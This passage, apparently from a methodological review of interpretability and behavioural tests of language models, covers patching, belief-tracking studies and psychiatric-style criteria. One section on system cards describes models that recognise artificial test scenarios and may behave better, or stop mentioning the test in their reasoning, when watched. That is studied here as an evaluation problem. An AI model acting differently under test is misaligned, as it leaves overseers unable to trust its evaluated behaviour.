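Patched and normal runs also become harder to compare. Models usually choose each token partly at random, so once a patch changes a word, everything after it may differ. The two runs then no longer have matching positions to copy activations between. Researchers have to compare many complete patched runs with many complete normal ones. If the model answers "basket" in 90 of 100 normal runs and 60 of 100 patched ones, the patch has an effect, but it may have worked through different text in each run.

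Researchers can also edit the chain of thought, for example by changing "John didn't see the move" to "John saw the move" partway through, and let the model continue. If the answer changes, the sentence can influence it. If it doesn't change, the model may have worked out John's belief again from the original story, much as a backup head takes over from an ablated one. Outsiders can do such experiments only if the developer lets them see and edit the chain of thought, and some developers show users only a summary.

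As with written arithmetic, a circuit for a single forward pass may explain only part of how a model reasons in writing. A model might use lookbacks to retrieve the right name for each sentence, but reach its conclusion about John's belief by combining the sentences it has written.

Tools can take over part of the task. If a model sends a sum to a calculator program, the heuristics in its neurons may contribute nothing to the answer. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an agent as a language model together with a harness, a program that writes its prompts, runs its tools and stores its notes. They point out that a capacity missing from the model may appear in the whole system. For example, in the cooperative card game Hanabi, models that had failed to coordinate played reasonably well once their harness added explicit steps for reasoning and checking.

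Some philosophers hold that a notebook someone reliably consults is part of that person's memory. By the same reasoning, an agent's notes on what each colleague has been told could be part of how it tracks beliefs. Patching the model's activations would then reveal only how it writes and uses the notes. The notes are easier to study than activations, because anyone who runs the harness can read them, or change one and see how the agent responds. But the result would apply only to that model with that harness, since a different harness might not keep such notes.

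### What developers report about their own models

Only the developer of a closed model can intervene on its internals. Besides the work on Chinchilla, the main examples of such interventions are Anthropic's studies of how Claude adds, how it detects injected concepts and which concepts it can report. These studies cover models up to Claude Opus 4.6, so frontier models have been examined to some extent, but most of the experiments used short prompts.

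Developers also report some internal evidence in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's system cards for some recent Claude models describe an experiment on whether a model behaves differently because it recognizes a test. Capable models often notice that a scenario looks artificial, and may then behave better. Telling a model that the scenario is real doesn't solve the problem, because this may itself suggest a test.

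Researchers look for a direction in the model's activations that distinguishes texts about being tested from ordinary texts. They then rerun the behavioral tests with that direction suppressed. If the model misbehaves more often than before, its earlier good behavior may have depended on recognizing the test.

Like the truth probes, the direction may represent something else, such as whether a scenario is fictional. Suppressing it could also impair the model's general judgment, so researchers need to suppress unrelated directions too and compare the effects. If the model's behavior doesn't change, the result is still ambiguous, because the model may recognize the test by other means. It might also stop mentioning the test in its chain of thought while still recognizing it.

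### What outsiders can check

Van Duijn and colleagues find developers' studies of their own frontier models insightful but question whether others can replicate them. Outsiders can repeat the method on an open-weight model. Failure there would cast doubt on the method, but success would show only that the method can work, not that the developer's conclusion about its own model is right.

Outsiders can also test the conclusion's predictions about the model's answers. If Claude estimates a sum on one path and works out its last digit on another, some kinds of errors should be more common than others. But several methods of addition can account for the same errors, as they did for GPT-4's sums that were off by a multiple of 10. To tell those methods apart by intervening on the model, outsiders have to ask the developer to run the experiment. Anthropic revised its workspace study partly in response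 to outside questions.

A claim about frontier models in general is harder to check than a claim about one of them. Trott notes that researchers have no access to other random seeds or earlier training checkpoints for most models. The available models also aren't a representative sample, because companies and laboratories built them for their own purposes. If a developer trained its largest model only once, even the developer can't tell whether a second run would produce the same circuit.

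For someone deciding whether to use a particular model, only the circuits in that model matter. But developers often train a model further after its release, and its circuits may then change in ways that a behavioral test can't detect, as one did in the 160-million-parameter Pythia model.

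## Designing studies that combine behavior and internal evidence

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that internal evidence can't stand alone because a study of a model's circuits can miss differences that appear only when the model's situation changes. A behavioral test alone can miss a change in those circuits.

### Belief and acceptance

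Their main example is the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between believing a claim and accepting it. Someone who accepts a claim treats it as settled when deciding how to act, whether or not they believe it. For example, a lawyer may accept that her client is innocent while she prepares the defense, but privately doubt it. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across situations, whereas what people accept depends on what is at stake. Both guide action and have to be fairly consistent, so a representation inside a model could meet Herrmann and Levinstein's four conditions for belief and still be an acceptance.

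We tell belief from acceptance in people by changing the evidence or the stakes and seeing what they still treat as true. Friedman and Duede doubt that current probes can draw this distinction. A probe learns to predict a label such as "true", and nobody has worked out what data would train one to separate believed statements from accepted ones.

Friedman and Duede have a similar worry about intentions. When Claude has settled on "hat" as the last word of a rhyming couplet, the alternative "cat" still influences the line. The philosopher Iwan Williams takes this as a sign that the model isn't committed to its choice in the way a person with an intention would be. Friedman and Duede reply that people often keep a plan B in mind and let it shape how they carry out plan A, so the finding is also consistent with the model being committed to "hat" and keeping "cat" as a fallback.

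They propose starting with behavior instead. They treat a language model as a participant in conversations and suggest varying four parts of its situation: its training and standing instructions, the prompt, the tools it can use, and the earlier conversation it can read. They cite an experiment by Geng and colleagues in which models gave their opinion on issues such as a ban on single-use plastics, and then chose between single-use and reusable utensils. Both their stated opinions and their choices shifted after they had debated an issue or read about it. Someone deciding how far to trust a model after a long conversation can use this result without settling whether the model has beliefs.

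A psychological tester can infer less from a model's shift after an argument, because a model that extrapolates from stories in which people change their minds this way would shift too.

Friedman and Duede object to current techniques, and better-designed interventions might meet their objection. Suppose researchers find a direction that encodes how firmly a model treats a claim as true, then raise the stakes in the prompt without changing the evidence. If the model had only accepted the claim, its activations should move along that direction, and holding them at their earlier value should keep its choice from changing. If it believed the claim, its activations should move along that direction when the evidence changes but not when the stakes change. This experiment still requires prompts that vary the stakes and the evidence, and a record of the model's choices, so it supports Friedman and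 Duede's view that internal evidence must be combined with evidence of behavior across situations.

They also want tests to be severe, the philosopher Deborah Mayo's term for tests that a false hypothesis would almost certainly fail. When they apply the idea to models, they instead require that a failure show that the model lacks the capacity, at least in that situation. A good test needs both properties. If 90% of models with the capacity pass and 5% of those without it do, a pass multiplies the odds that a model has the capacity by 0.9 / 0.05 = 18, and a failure divides them by 0.95 / 0.1 = 9.5.

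### Three criteria from psychiatry

Schulz and Scheuber propose three criteria that a study must meet before it can claim that a machine's state, such as GPT-4's "anxiety", corresponds to a process in people. They adapted each criterion from a standard in psychiatry or a neighboring field.

The cause criterion requires that the model's history caused the change. To test this, researchers compare the model with an identical copy without that history, which nobody can do with a person. They also check whether the change persists in a new conversation. A trauma story in the prompt doesn't change the model's parameters, so its effect ends with the conversation, while further training can have a lasting effect.

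The alternatives criterion requires ruling out every explanation for the change except a process shared with people. In clinical neuropsychology, a low memory score may reflect poor concentration or deliberate failure, so clinicians check for these separately. On a recognition test with two options, someone who remembers nothing should get about half the answers right, so a score far below half suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. For language models, the alternative explanations include extrapolation from training text, a character the model has learned to play, a preference for certain answer options, and general damage from an intervention.

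The correspondence criterion requires the change to match one theory of the human process and not its rivals. As in the research on helplessness, testing this takes an intervention whose predicted results differ between the theories. Schulz and Scheuber's example is compulsive behavior, such as continuing to work for a reward that has become worthless. One theory attributes it to weak goal-directed control, in which people have a poor grasp of which action earns which outcome, and the other to habits that repetition has made too strong. The table gives each theory's predictions for an artificial agent that behaves this way.

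| Test | Weak goal-directed control | Excess habit |
|---|---|---|
| Compare short and long training | Compulsive after both | Compulsive only after long training |
| Ask which action earns which outcome | Poor knowledge | Intact knowledge |
| Silence the pathway from cue to response | Still compulsive | No longer compulsive |

A model trained on text might produce the pattern in the first two rows of the last column by extrapolating from published work on habits, which describes it. Silencing a pathway, as in the last row, avoids this problem because it leaves the input unchanged. But this requires an agent whose habit pathway researchers can separate from the rest, which current architectures rarely allow.

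### Forecasts and told copies

To test whether extrapolation could explain a result, researchers can ask whether someone who knows the literature but has never seen the experiment would have predicted it. Schulz and Scheuber use other language models for this, and require at least two, from developers other than the one whose model is under study. Under several wordings of the request, each model forecasts the scores once for a person who has read the text and once for a model that has. The researchers decide beforehand how close a forecast must be to count as a match.

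For the GPT-4 anxiety study, the forecasting models predicted the rise and fall in scores, though not the score in every condition. All of them said they didn't know the study, which makes recall less likely but doesn't rule it out. Schulz and Scheuber also repeated the experiment on four other models, and the rise and fall appeared in all four. In the original study, scores had also fallen after a vacuum-cleaner manual meant as a neutral text, but that effect didn't reappear.

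Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell further after the relaxation texts than any forecasting model had predicted, and it did so in repeated runs. A forecast can miss for reasons unrelated to anxiety, so the larger drop is not necessarily a sign of something like relief. The developer may have trained the model to answer questions about its feelings in a certain way, or the model may be sensitive to details of the wording. A learned character or a habit of using one end of a rating scale could also produce an unexpected score. Schulz and Scheuber therefore treat the missed forecast as a starting point for a mechanistic study, in which researchers might use an intervention to find the cause.

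A forecast needs a text that the forecasting models can read. If training produced the state, there is no such text, so Schulz and Scheuber propose a "told copy", a copy of the model from before the training whose prompt contains the training examples or a description of the training. If the told copy changes in the same way as the trained model, reading about the training is enough to produce the effect. If it doesn't, the training had some effect that reading about it did not reproduce.

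That second conclusion holds only if the told copy can use such a description on some other task, because a small model may be unable to use any description. Results from a told copy also can't rule out a learned character, which rewards during training can strengthen. To test that explanation, researchers have to intervene on the character, for example by removing a feature associated with it.

### What 43 studies tested

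Schulz and Scheuber applied the criteria to 43 published studies that describe machines in psychiatric terms or induce a comparable state in them.

| Criterion | Met | Partly met | Not tested | Contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | 11 | 25 | 7 | – |
| Alternatives | 0 | 15 | 14 | 13 |
| Correspondence | 0 | 8 | 35 | – |

The alternatives criterion did not apply to one study. "Contradicted" means that a study's own data supported another explanation. In 12 of the 13 studies labeled "contradicted", a description, an instruction or a change in the input's content was enough to reproduce at least part of the effect.

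No study measured a forecast or ran a told copy, so none tested whether extrapolation from training text could explain its results. Nine studies did not need such a test, because their machines had never trained on text or because every condition received the same input. Three of those nine studied language models, so internal interventions have already ruled out this explanation in a few cases, although the representation that researchers changed may itself come from text about people.

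Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, separately coded the 43 studies. They classified 41 the same way but agreed less on the alternatives criterion, and no person has checked their work. In one of the studies, Schulz trained 16 pairs of identical copies of a small language model. Both copies in a pair took the same actions and earned the same number of rewards, but only one copy's rewards depended on its actions. That copy later learned a new task faster in all 16 pairs. Schulz and Scheuber still classify the result as untested because the study had no told copy.

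### Removing an ability and rerunning the benchmarks

Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Profiling*, combined internal and behavioral evidence by damaging particular abilities in a model and measuring which benchmark scores fell. They chose ten abilities, such as deductive reasoning and recall of facts, and had OpenAI's o4-mini write 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each. They then estimated how much the answers to an ability's questions depended on each parameter θ of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

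importance = |θ × (change in error per unit change in θ)|

This approximates how much the error would change if the parameter were zero. For each ability, they set the most important 1.024% of the MLP parameters to zero and ran ten standard benchmarks. They measured the effect as

impact = (score before − score after) / (score before − score from guessing)

If a score falls from 70% to 61% on a test where guessing gets 25%, the impact is 9 / 45 = 0.2.

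Benchmarks often depended on abilities that their names don't suggest. On LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, removing the parameters for deductive reasoning had less impact (0.019) than removing those for reasoning about time (0.033). On GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems, recall of facts (0.091) mattered more than quantitative reasoning (0.060).

These differences are small, and removing the same number of randomly chosen parameters would show how much of each drop comes from general damage. Some of the reported figures are also inconsistent. When Kim and colleagues removed the parameters for recalling details of a passage, accuracy on a set of factual questions fell from 17.9% to 12.0%. Their formula gives an impact of 0.33, but they list it as 0.088.

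The ability labels are also circular. Ten people looked at a sample of the questions and picked the intended ability 92% of the time. This indicates what a person would need to answer them, but the model may answer differently. If Llama answers the deduction questions by matching words, the method will find its word-matching parameters and label them "deductive reasoning". The method can show that two tests rely on some of the same parameters, but not which ability those parameters provide.

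### Validating a model by how it reaches its answers

Social scientists also use language models to label texts, for example to mark whether an interview expresses ambition for a child's education. They usually validate the labels by checking that people agree with them. In *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?*, Pita (2026) objects that a model and a person can agree because they make the same mistake. In a study by Matz and colleagues, ChatGPT and human raters judged romantic attraction from transcripts of speed dates. Their judgments correlated at 0.21 to 0.35 with each other, but only at about 0.12 with whether the couple exchanged contact details. Both had apparently taken negative words as a sign of rejection.

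Pita's remedy draws on Messick, who held that validating a test includes showing that people answer it by the process it is supposed to measure. Researchers break a concept into the parts that its theory requires. For moral concern about care, a model has to answer three yes-or-no questions about a text: whether it mentions suffering or vulnerability, whether the welfare of a sentient being is at stake, and whether the writer takes a stance on it. The model quotes a passage in support of each answer, and a stated rule combines the answers. One such rule is

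P(care) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃))

Each answer a is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and researchers fit b and the weights w to labels people assigned. Suppose b is −3 and the weights are 5, 0.2 and 0.1. A text that only mentions suffering then gets a probability of 0.88, and answering yes to the other two questions as well raises it only to 0.91. The rule would therefore label a neutral report of an injury as moral concern. Researchers would see this problem from the weights even if the rule's labels usually matched people's.

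In the proposal, researchers carry out the last step themselves, outside the model, which makes that step visible. Pita does not examine the model's internals, so the method provides no evidence of how the model answers each question, and the passage the model quotes may not be what led to its answer. Pita also reports no data from using the method. But the smaller questions could guide an internal study, because each one gives researchers something specific to look for. For a false-belief story, the questions might be whether John saw the cat being moved, whether anyone told him about it, and where he thinks the cat is now. Patching can then test whether the model's answer about John's belief depends on what he saw and heard.

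### A worked design for a false-belief study

The following hypothetical study tests whether a model keeps a record of where a character thinks an object is and uses that record to answer questions about the character. The sample sizes and thresholds come from simple calculations, not from a published study.

The researchers first list strategies other than belief tracking that a model might use. It might always name the object's original location, name that location only if the character left, or name the place where the character last saw the object, ignoring anything the character heard. The researchers then write five versions of each story, so that each of these strategies gives a different answer from belief tracking on at least one version. In the example below, John puts the cat in a basket and Mark moves it to a box.

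| Version | Belief tracking | Old place | Old place if John left | Last seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John leaves before the move | basket | basket | basket | basket |
| John stays and watches | box | basket | box | box |
| John leaves but watches through a window | box | basket | basket | box |
| John stays but is asleep | basket | basket | box | basket |
| John leaves, and Anna phones to tell him | box | basket | basket | basket |

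The researchers write 200 stories with different plots, which makes 1,000 items across all versions. Twenty people answer each item, and the researchers keep a story only if at least 18 give the expected answer to every version, replacing the rest. They also ask the model simple questions about the scene, such as whether John can see through the window, so that they don't mistake a failure to understand the scene for a failure to track beliefs. Shah and colleagues recommend measuring a model's behavior in more than one way, so the researchers record both its written answers and the probabilities it assigns to "basket" and "box".

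The study continues only if the model gets at least 80% of each version right. Even perfect scores could come from extrapolating from text, so the researchers then intervene inside the model.

The researchers patch activations into the story in which Anna phones to tell John about the move. The activations come from a story in which a cat moves from a drawer to a cupboard and Anna phones about dinner instead. John is away and gets a call in both stories, so the patch shouldn't carry over a difference in whether he was present. If the patch carries a reference to the old place, the model should now answer "basket", which is wrong for both stories. If it carries the word itself, the model should answer "drawer". Before looking inside the model, the researchers publish their predictions for four questions, all of which the unpatched model should answer with "box".

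| Question | Record of John's belief | One record of the cat's place | Record used only to report John's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does John think the cat is? | basket | basket | basket |
| Where will John look for it? | basket | basket | box |
| Where is the cat? | box | basket | box |
| Where does Mark think it is? | box | basket | box |

The researchers use 100 of the stories to find the mechanism. Using only the stories with phone calls and the question "Where does John think the cat is?", they search for a layer, a position and a small number of directions where the patch changes the answer. They also patch the whole activation at the same place, because a trained direction can have effects that the model doesn't normally produce. Then they freeze their choices.

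The researchers use the other 100 stories for the test. The patch should change the answer to "basket" in at least 80 of them for each of the first two questions, and in no more than 10 for each of the last two. If the true rate for one of the first two questions is 90%, fewer than one study in a thousand will fall short of 80. If the true rate is 65%, about one study in a thousand will reach 80. The researchers count stories rather than versions because five versions of one story aren't independent.

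They also apply the patch to the stories in which John watches through a window. If the directions encode what Anna said on the phone, the patch should not override what John saw. If they encode John's belief, the patch should change the answer to "basket" however he formed that belief.

To test whether the mechanism works beyond these stories, the researchers write 50 stories in each of four new formats: stories in which someone lies to John, stories with three characters, stories written as email threads, and stories in which the model has to use a tool to send Mark to where John will look. With 40 successes out of 50 in one format, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 67% to 89%, which is narrow enough to distinguish a mechanism that usually works from one that rarely does.

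The items the model got wrong need a separate test. Suppose it answers 450 of the 500 items in the test half correctly. The researchers then patch in the correct belief for each of the other 50. If this corrects 40 of the answers, the model probably used its record, but the record held the wrong place. If it corrects only 5, the model must usually have reached its wrong answers in some other way. In that case, the researchers should report the share of items to which the claim applies.

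They repeat the main test with 99 random sets of directions at the same place, changing the activations by the same amount. If all the sets were equally effective, the real one would have a 1 in 100 chance of coming first. This takes 100 stories × 4 questions × 100 interventions = 40,000 forward passes. They also train directions on stories with shuffled answers, to measure how much a flexible search can achieve when there is nothing to find.

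To check for general damage, the researchers apply the patch while the model answers 500 unrelated questions about grammar, arithmetic and geography. If the patch changes whether the model is right on 4% of the questions, the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy extends about 1.8 percentage points on either side of the estimate. A drop in accuracy of more than 5 points would suggest that the patch disrupts the model as a whole.

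Finally, researchers repeat the study in a second model family, such as Qwen after Llama. They have to search for the directions again, since these differ between models, but they keep the same predictions and thresholds. If the second model passes the behavioral tests but fails the internal ones, the claim holds only for the first model.

Two results would refute the claim that this is the model's record of John's belief. If the patch changes the model's answer about where John thinks the cat is, but changes its prediction of where he will look in fewer than 50 of the 100 stories, the model doesn't generally use the record to predict what John will do. If the patch changes the answer to "Where is the cat?" in more than 50 stories, the record isn't specifically about John. Results between these limits and the thresholds for success would be inconclusive.

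Finding no such record would be weaker evidence against the claim, because backup components or an unusual encoding could hide it. As a check, the researchers run the same search for a record of where the cat really is. If the search finds that record and the patch works in 90 of 100 stories, but the search finds nothing for John's belief, the method is probably not at fault. The model may work out John's belief again for each question instead of keeping a record of it.
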